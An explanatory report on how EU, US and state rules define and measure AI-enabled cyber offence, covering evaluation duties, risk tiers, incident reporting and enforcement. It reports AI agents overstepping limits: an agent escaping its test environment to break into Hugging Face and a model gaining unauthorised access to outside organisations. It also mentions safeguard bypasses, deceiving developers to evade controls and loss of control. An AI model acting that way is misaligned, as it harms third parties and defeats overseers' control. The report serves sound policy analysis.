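# Cyber offence enabled by general-purpose AI: how regulators and evaluators define and measure the risk

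## What is AI-enabled cyber offence, and why is it a public security matter?

Cyber offence is the use of computers to break into, disrupt or steal from systems without permission. In AI-enabled cyber offence, a general-purpose AI model does some or all of the work. General-purpose models are trained on broad data and can do many different tasks. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model doesn't have to be built for hacking to be useful to an intruder, because it can already read and write code, a skill that developers work hard to improve for ordinary programmers. Models can now find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and, in tests, attack whole simulated networks unaided. Governments treat this as a risk to public security because of how software fails and who depends on it.

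### Vulnerabilities, exploits and safeguards

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Once a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it can write a correction, called a patch, which users must then install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so even careful users have no patch to install.

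Known flaws do a great deal of the damage in cyberattacks, although zero-days get most of the attention. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found that even state-linked hackers often got in through vulnerabilities that victims had been slow to patch (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). So an AI model can help an attacker without discovering anything new. Groups associated with nation-states have already used AI systems to analyse publicly known vulnerabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

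Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, but in order to patch them. Specialists therefore call vulnerability discovery dual-use, meaning that it serves both harmful and legitimate ends. Defensive use is extensive. Martin described a British government pilot that used advanced models to examine live government systems and found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. The volunteers and companies that develop the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of autumn 2026.

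Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse of a model. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor accounts for suspicious activity, or restrict a product to organisations it has vetted. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, reported that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they had examined, although the time needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Safeguards can also be too strict, since a model that refuses every question about security is no use to the people who patch vulnerabilities.

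Monitoring and restricted access also depend on the developer running the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves) and run it on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot recall such a model, that users can strip its safeguards more easily, and that an attacker can work offline, where no company sees the requests.

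### How AI could raise the risk

An intrusion has several stages. Attackers choose a target and research it, then look for a weakness and prepare the means to exploit it. They get in, try to keep their access, and then carry out their aim, such as stealing data or destroying systems. Help with one stage leaves the others to be done, so a model that is very good at finding flaws in code may still be far from able to carry out an attack.

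AI could make this worse by increasing the number of people able to attack. Most would-be intruders have always lacked the skill, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware to people who could not have produced them. AI could also let already capable attackers hit more targets at once, exploit flaws sooner after they become public, and use fewer staff. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) leans towards this second possibility, judging that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue it.

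Whether an attacker is a novice or a professional matters for both policy and measurement. A model's refusal may well stop a novice who doesn't know how to rephrase the question, but it is a much weaker obstacle to an intelligence service, which has the patience to work around it and the money to run its own open-weight model. Evaluators define uplift as how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the tools already available. A large uplift for students is weak evidence of the uplift for professionals, who may gain more because they know what to ask for, or less because they could already do the work without the model.

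Full automation would blur the distinction between the two routes. Human labour limits how many attacks a group can run. A model that could complete an attack alone would remove that limit for experts, and novices would not need to learn how to carry out the attack themselves.

Harm can also come from a model acting without authorisation, even when no person intends an attack. Developers increasingly deploy models as agents, systems that take actions on a computer with little supervision. An agent might break into a system that its user never told it to touch, either because the break-in helps with the assigned task or because training has left it with a goal that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies this risk as a malfunction rather than malicious use. The most extreme case is what the report calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's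 control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control would require the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is, and some consider it implausible, but an agent could carry out a smaller unauthorised intrusion without it.

Tests of hacking ability are relevant to both paths, because a model needs that ability to break into a network whether it is following instructions or acting on its own initiative. Otherwise, the two paths require different evidence and different remedies. Banning malicious customers does not prevent attacks by an agent whose user is honest, and a score on a hacking test does not show whether a model would attack unprompted.

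### What falls outside the subject

AI-enabled cyber offence is often confused with the security of AI systems themselves, which concerns how well a model resists attack rather than how well it can carry one out. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read, corrupt the data a system relies on, or tamper with a model during its development so that it later misbehaves. The two topics overlap, because an attacker who compromises the AI in a company's cyber defences has weakened the company, and a hijacked agent could in principle be used for further intrusion.

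The other is ordinary fraud that uses AI-written text or faked video. The criminal deceives a person and may never break into a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* excludes phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) from its discussion of cyberattacks and includes it only for comparison. An earlier NCSC assessment, covering the period to 2027, also covered only AI in cyber intrusion and left out wider threats such as influence operations.

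The distinction between deception and hacking matters for reading statistics, even though it is a bit artificial in practice because intrusions often start with a deceptive email. The international expert group thought it very likely that AI had contributed to the recent growth in phishing and deepfakes. It found only a limited contribution to the theft of data and credentials, probably secondary to other causes. Figures on "AI-enabled cybercrime" that combine these categories will therefore make the evidence that AI has contributed to hacking look stronger than it is.

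### Why governments treat it as public security

Most crimes have a limited number of victims because the criminal has to deal with each one. Software removes much of that limit because millions of machines may run the same program, and a flaw in it affects each machine until the owner installs the patch.

WannaCry is a well-documented example, though it involved no AI. It was ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment for access to them. It spread around the world on 12 May 2017 and affected over 200,000 computer systems, according to ITPro's *WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, report estimates*. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for the UK Parliament, found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. The attack also infected another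 603 organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices, and five hospitals had to divert emergency patients.

Every infected organisation had the same vulnerability. The health service's technology body had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch their systems, but many had not done so. The head of the National Audit Office called the attack "relatively unsophisticated". It ended early only because a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped the program from locking more machines.

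The cost of the attack is uncertain. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimated it at £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost patient care and £73 million in IT support, almost all of it in the weeks after the attack. Because nobody had collected the costs systematically, officials assumed that the attack disrupted 1% of care for one week, and estimated the IT costs from each organisation's size and how badly it was affected. Alford's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* reported a much lower estimate from researchers at Imperial College London, who put the value of activity lost at directly affected hospitals at almost £6 million. The two estimates mostly count different things. Neither is large relative to the budget of a national health service, but money is a poor measure of the harm, which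 included 13,500 outpatient appointments cancelled at the directly affected hospitals, 139 of them for patients with suspected cancer.

Losses from a cyberattack can also spread from one company to another, so a company's own security protects it only in part. NotPetya, destructive malware that the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, struck a month after WannaCry. The White House put the damage at billions of dollars, and the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) traced the effects through supply chains and found that disruption at the firms NotPetya hit directly spread to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits four-fold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost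 more.

Electricity depends on software too. In December 2015 an attack on the Ukrainian grid cut power to nearly 230,000 people, CyberScoop reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) attributes both that attack and NotPetya to officers of Russian military intelligence. The officers have not stood trial, and police and courts have little power over attackers linked to a state. State involvement is common. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) records a lecture in which Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said there had been more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026. The agency believed about three quarters had links to states.

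AI also allows the skill of attacking to be copied. It takes years to train a skilled intruder, who can then work on only a few targets at a time. Anyone with a capable model and enough computing power can run many copies of it in parallel, day and night. Martin reported that Horne warned of this change of scale in November 2026, saying that AI let people find and exploit far more long-tolerated flaws, although it had introduced no new ways to attack.

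One fair objection is that defenders can run copies too, so AI might leave everyone safer. The NCSC expects defenders to keep the structural advantage, since they own the systems and can change them, but only with investment and disciplined adoption. At the time of Horne's warning, experts had seen a surge in vulnerabilities found and fixed, but no matching rise in exploitation. By December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* was arguing that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

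WannaCry suggests that the optimistic case is weakest on installing patches. The NHS had a patch and two months of warnings, but it had not installed the patch across its hundreds of separate organisations, some of which used old equipment. A model that writes patches faster does not by itself get them onto a hospital's machines. If AI speeds up attackers more than it speeds up installation, defenders could lose ground even with better tools.

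### Who defines the risk and who measures it

Some of the definitions come from legislators. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, names cyber offence as one of its specified systemic risks. Other definitions come from companies, in frameworks that describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These frameworks often set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. At the time of the report, most of this risk management was voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it law.

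Government institutes do some of the measuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests advanced models and works with their developers to fix weaknesses before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers also test their own models, so the same company may set a threshold and then judge whether its model has crossed it. Independent research groups and security firms provide a check on both, but a limited one, because developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information. When the UK government published AISI's results, it cautioned that they show what models can do in controlled tests and do not assess real-world risk.

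## How does European Union law define it?

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds companies across the Union, defines a broad category called systemic risk and places duties on companies whose models carry it. The Act does not define cyber offence itself. That definition, along with most of the detail about hacking, comes from a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts wrote to help those companies comply.

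### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the provider, its term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Criminal law, rather than the Act, applies to people who use the model to break into a network.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever a company releases a more capable model. On its own, it would let a model drop out of the category after a few years even if it was still just as useful to an intruder. Article 51 limits this problem by presuming that any model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models. An alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts can lead to a designation, according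 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale across the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Hacking fits most obviously under public security, although an attack on hospitals would also affect public health. The negative effects can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider can't wait for an attack before assessing the risk.

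Recital 110 connects this general language to hacking. In it, the legislators noted that international work on AI risk had drawn attention to offensive cyber capabilities, including vulnerability discovery, exploitation and operational use. Recitals are numbered explanations that come before a regulation's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties.

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty concerns attacks on the provider, but it also matters for cyber offence, because someone who steals a copy of the model can run it without the provider's monitoring.

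### The Code's definition, clause by clause

The Code appeared on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. However, a company that follows the Code can still breach the Act.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists four "specified systemic risks": cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must assess these four in every case, and they look for other systemic risks through a process of their own.

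The definition begins with "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The word "enabling" bases the risk on what a model makes possible, so the definition can apply even if the provider never meant the model for hacking. The word also leaves open who carries out the attack. The definition later mentions malicious actors, which suggests people, but only after the word "including", which the Code's glossary treats as introducing a minimum rather than a full list. An agent's breaking into networks without instructions could therefore count as cyber offence. It would also fit loss of control, which the Code describes as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

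The definition uses "large-scale" and "sophisticated" together, so the natural reading is that an attack must be both. Read strictly, it would exclude a model that helped someone repeat WannaCry, which was large-scale but relatively unsophisticated. However, the Code requires signatories to interpret the list of risks in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. A repeat of WannaCry would probably be covered because of its severity, but a provider could still cite the wording to argue for a narrower reading.

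Attacks on critical systems, such as critical infrastructure, are only one example of what the definition covers. Thousands of simultaneous intrusions into ordinary companies would also qualify.

The definition then gives two alternatives. A model may significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or it may significantly increase the potential impact of offensive operations. The first alternative fits novices and the second fits professionals, so a provider that shows its model is useless to novices has addressed only half of the definition. The Code's entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks gives the same alternatives almost word for word.

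The definition gives automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling as examples. The glossary doesn't define "operational use", but the term most naturally means help during a live intrusion. Attack scaling means attacking more targets with the same effort.

The first three examples come almost directly from recital 110. The Code adds attack scaling, which is closest to the "at scale" language of Article 3(65). All four illustrate how a model might contribute to a large attack, but none is a systemic risk in its own right, which matters greatly for companies that sell vulnerability discovery to defenders.

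The experts made the definition more demanding as they redrafted it. Their first draft, from November 2024, described cyber offence as risks related to offensive cyber capabilities such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation, so hacking skill was nearly enough by itself to meet the definition. The final text requires a link between that skill and a large, sophisticated attack. This better describes what governments fear and is also harder to test, because evaluators can measure a skill directly but have to argue that the link exists.

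### Where the definition fits the Act, and where it strains

The Code derives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk from Article 3(65). The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can propagate at scale across the value chain.

Cyber offence meets the market condition most easily, because so many European businesses run the same software. The specificity condition is harder to meet. Intruders broke into networks long before general-purpose models existed, so only the additional attacks that the best models make possible can be specific to them. This makes the legal test similar to a test of uplift. The answer also changes over time, because once a freely available model can do the same thing, a provider could argue that its own model adds nothing.

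Cyber offence fits the value chain condition least well. In the Act, the value chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. A dangerous capability spreads along that chain, but the damage from a cyberattack mostly spreads through the victim's suppliers and customers, as NotPetya's did. Because the Code specifies cyber offence in advance, signatories do not have to resolve this mismatch before assessing the risk. It could matter more for a company that has not signed the Code and disputes that the risk is systemic.

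The Code also lists contributing characteristics, which fit hacking better. They include harm that happens faster than anyone can respond, harm that triggers further harm, and harm that a few people can cause to many.

A further list covers sources of systemic risk, the factors that might produce it alone or in combination. Offensive cyber capabilities come first among the model capabilities. The list also includes the balance between offence and defence, including how many malicious actors there are and how able and motivated they are. Other factors are access to tools, how the developer releases the model, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. Two models with identical hacking scores can therefore carry different risks under the Code if one is an open-weight release and the other is available only through a monitored service. A model's risk can also change while the model stays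 the same, for example because defenders have patched the flaws it is good at finding.

### What a provider has to do

A signatory must first write a safety framework describing how it will manage systemic risks, and then apply it to each model. For cyber offence, it develops risk scenarios, which describe how a large attack might happen with the model's help. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, so a company has considerable freedom to choose which attackers to consider.

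Evaluators must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the misuse actors in the company's scenarios could. If those actors include a well-funded criminal group, the company must give its testers comparable skill, tools and computing power, whereas amateur effort is enough if the scenarios include only amateurs. Testers should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

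The evaluations must meet three standards. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test, which requires, for example, adequate sample sizes and keeping the test questions out of the model's training data. External validity means that the result is a usable proxy for behaviour outside the test, which a provider can support by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Reproducibility means that others can obtain the same results. For hacking, external validity is by far the hardest to achieve, because a safe test runs on a simulated network, without the staff who might notice an attack on a real one.

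Outside evaluators must also test the model. A signatory may skip this testing if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators and found none.

The results feed into risk tiers, which are levels of risk that the company defines itself. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the tiers to refer to model capabilities, to be measurable, and to include at least one that the model has not reached. Because of this last condition, a company whose model reaches the top tier must define a higher one. A company can use other criteria for less well-understood risks, but it must use tiers for cyber offence and the other specified risks.

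The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. The forecast gives the regulator some warning and lets anyone with access to it check the company's judgement later.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in capability and safeguards that fail. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and repeat the assessment.

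Before release, the company sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The company also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. Companies generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, and sooner if something undermines the reasoning, such as a development that weakens the external validity of earlier tests.

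If a serious incident occurs, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm. It is counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of a model's parameters from secure storage | 5 days |
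| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Updates are due at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The two-day category covers only "irreversible" disruption, so an attack like WannaCry, from which hospitals recovered, might fall under the five-day rule. The deadline may never start for an open-weight model, because the developer can't see how it is used.

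### Why "significantly" has no number

The Code sets no figure for how far barriers must fall, or how much impact must grow, before the change is significant.

There are good reasons for not setting a number. There is no agreed unit for measuring a barrier to entry, and any test score would soon be out of date. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research from AISI suggesting that the length of cybersecurity task the best models can complete alone has been doubling over months, not years. A score that looked alarming in July 2025 would have been unremarkable by the end of 2026. A published number would also give developers a target to stay just below, and it might be the wrong number for either novices or professionals.

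The drawback is that each company does the measuring and also decides what the results mean. Two providers with equally capable models could set their tiers at different levels and both say they had followed the Code. The AI Office would then have to show that a tier was inappropriate, which is harder than showing that a model had crossed a fixed threshold. Vagueness can also hurt the companies, because they face large fines without knowing exactly where the boundary is.

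Parts of this subject can be defined with numbers. In the part of the Code about protecting models from theft, Samwald and colleagues define the outside attacker that a company must guard against as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Regulators could treat cyber offence the same way, by describing a reference attacker and a reference target and then asking how much time and money the model saves the attacker. This measure would go out of date more slowly than a benchmark score, but someone would still have to decide how large a saving counts.

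It seems right that the definition puts no number on "significantly", because signatories have to assess cyber offence whatever the word means. The lack of a number anywhere else seems harder to defend, because a common reference point would help most when companies set their risk tiers and judge whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office could supply one without reopening the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the text in line with its guidance.

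### Three cases

A single persuasive phishing message written by a model falls outside the definition. It is neither large-scale nor sophisticated, and writing it takes no high-impact capability, since much older models can produce fluent text. The Code's entry on harmful manipulation doesn't cover it either, because that entry concerns large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition would apply if the message were one step in an automated campaign that selects thousands of targets and breaks into their systems one after another. The provider would then assess the whole campaign, in which the quality of the prose is probably a minor factor.

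The second model finds flaws for a company that owns the software and wants to patch it. This is automated vulnerability discovery, the first of the four examples, but it is also something regulators want more companies to do. The conflict is mostly resolved because the Code applies to the model rather than to each use of it. The owner's project enables no attack, but the same model may be able to find flaws for someone who doesn't own the software, and the provider has to assess that possibility across everyone who could get access. One safeguard suggested in the Code is to limit access to vetted users at first. The signatories also recognise the value of methods that reduce a risk while preserving beneficial capabilities, so providers are not expected to make their models refuse all discussion of vulnerabilities.

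The third model can compromise a hardened network, one set up to resist intrusion, with no human help. This fits the definition closely. Full automation helps both novices and professionals, so both alternatives apply. The provider could still dispute the evidence. If the network was a simulation without active defenders, the provider could reasonably question what the result implies for a real company, but it would have to explain the difference under the external validity standard. It could also argue that one network is not a large-scale attack, but that argument is weak when customers can run many copies of the model at once.

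The provider may still legally release the third model, but it must first show that safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and it must have defined a worse tier that the model has not reached. The case for its safeguards would be much harder to make for an open-weight release. If the model broke into a real network during a task that didn't call for it, the provider would also have a loss-of-control problem, and would probably have five days to report it.

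### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers cyber offence. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Act still applies to any of them that offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, but they have to demonstrate compliance by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety and security chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may also shape expectations outside Europe.

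The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

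According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. Limited capacity may be part of the reason. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

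The AI Office's first known use of its formal powers concerns hacking by AI systems. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

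The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 2026, calls these events "loss-of-control incidents". The label is reasonable, since nobody had told the models to attack those organisations, but it means the first enforcement effort may do little to clarify the definition of cyber offence. That effort may not even establish that the Act covers the events, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act's research exemption extends to a model under test. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

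Guidance on cyber offence itself is at an early stage. In its July 2026 Action Plan, the European Commission promised criteria for the outside evaluators that the Code requires, and an EU capacity for testing models, including on cybersecurity, in 2027. It also planned a blueprint by the end of 2026 for giving European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, without new obligations for providers. The criteria would help settle who is qualified to test a model, but not how much help to an attacker is significant. The Scientific Panel might take up that question, but at its meeting on 23 November, its members were still deciding what their first work on cyber risk should cover.

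## How do other governments define it?

The United States included hacking in a definition of risky AI models in October 2023, almost two years before the EU's Code of Practice appeared. That definition lasted less than fifteen months. California and New York have since published definitions based on the size of a possible disaster, while the federal government uses a classified level of hacking ability. Britain has no statutory definition and tests models by agreement with their developers.

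### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". It covered models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. Such a model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. One of the order's three examples of such tasks was "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automating the work of discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities across many possible targets.

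This definition is based on capability, so a model could meet it before anyone had used it in an attack, and even if the developer had added safeguards. That makes sense for a reporting rule, because officials wanted to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed. The wording about easy modification also covered open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards.

The order mentioned non-experts only in its example on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For hacking, the test was how powerful and wide-ranging the operations were, so a model could qualify even if it helped only professionals, and might not qualify if it only brought beginners up to ordinary competence. The EU's later definition covers both kinds of model.

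Companies developing these models, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and how they protected the models' parameters. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could find vulnerabilities and develop exploits.

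In practice, whether a company had to report depended on how much computing power it used to train a model. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. By default, a separate provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies treated any model above 10²⁶ operations, if trained on a large enough computing cluster, as potentially useful for malicious hacking. Computing power is easy to count, and a company knows the figure before training starts. But it is a crude measure of hacking ability, because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do.

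President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Some of the technical work continued after the order ended. The order had directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, to create guidance and benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST's second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from January 2025, includes an appendix on cyber misuse and advises developers to estimate a model's marginal risk, a concept close to uplift. The guidance is voluntary, and developers also gave NIST access to their models voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but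 did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every leading company.

### California's "catastrophic risk"

California's SB 53 takes a different approach and starts from the harm. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and its duties began on 1 January 2026, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" through several conditions that must all hold:

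- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- Something the developer does with a frontier model, from building and storing it to using or releasing it, will "materially contribute" to the harm. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- The harm is severe enough: either more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or property losses exceed $1 billion.
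- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or engages in certain conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

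The words about human oversight apply to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes, because they describe the "conduct", which includes cyberattacks. If a criminal group uses a model to break into a hospital network, and its members choose the target, read the model's output and approve each step, they are supervising the conduct. The attack therefore falls outside the cyberattack provision, however many people it hurts. The legislature knew how to cover assistance to people, because it did so in the part about weapons, but it did not cover assistance with hacking.

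The provision on evading control is unlikely to fill the gap, because a model that follows a criminal's instructions is under its user's control. If the criminal got past the model's safeguards, a prosecutor could argue that the model evaded its developer's control, but it is more natural to say that the criminal evaded it.

The Act could be read more widely. The legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the possible catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and courts must interpret the Act liberally to serve its purposes. The Act also doesn't define "cyberattack" or "meaningful". If a person named a target, started an agent and walked away, the attack would probably count, because nobody oversaw the agent's conduct even though a human gave the instruction. It is less clear whether the attack would count if the person glanced at a progress report every few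 hours. Only a very liberal interpretation would cover an attack that a skilled team directs throughout, which is how a professional group might well use a model.

The damage thresholds also exclude a lot of harm. WannaCry cost the NHS an estimated £92 million, far below $1 billion, and most of that was for IT support rather than destroyed property. NotPetya cost far more, but much of the cost of such attacks is lost business, which may not count as "damage to, or loss of, property" even though the Act includes intangible property. The Act expressly excludes falls in share value. Thousands of separate intrusions might also fail the single-incident condition, but they could qualify under the EU Code.

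The Act also excludes risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A company can therefore defend its model by showing that a textbook contains the same information, but not by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer. Under EU law, a provider could use a freely available rival model to argue that its own adds no risk. The Act's exclusion gives companies little protection when a model carries out an attack autonomously, because the danger then comes from what the model does rather than from information it provides.

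### What California requires

Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish, and comply with, a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models.

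Incident reporting is narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An intrusion counts if it causes harm on the catastrophic scale, or if the developer loses control of the model and someone is hurt or killed. An AI agent's intrusion into Hugging Face in 2026 caused no known harm of either kind. It could still count under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but that clause requires evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour. The EU Code would require developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if it caused no injury or billion-dollar loss.

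The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish or report required information, makes false statements, or doesn't follow its own framework. The Act doesn't set a level of hacking ability at which a company must withhold a model.

Companies can cover human-directed hacking in their frameworks anyway. But the state may not be able to punish a company for breaking that part, because the Act defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and those risks don't clearly include human-directed hacking. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to some of the Act's definitions every year, but the definition of "catastrophic risk" is not one of them.

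### New York's RAISE Act

New York has adopted California's definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures of fifty people and one billion dollars, the same 10²⁶ operations, and the same requirement that a cyberattack occur without meaningful human oversight. It would therefore also exclude the attack on the hospital network, because a criminal group directed it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

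Under an earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, harm inflicted by a third party could count if the developer's activities had made it substantially easier or more likely. The final Act omits this provision. The omission probably matters more for weapons than for hacking, because the earlier bill also counted a model's crimes only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention.

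The duties are somewhat stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This is closer to company registration than to licensing, because the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and nobody has to approve the model. The regulator can recommend changes to any part of the Act in its annual reports, which start in 2028, so it could propose covering attacks that people direct.

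### The federal order of June 2026

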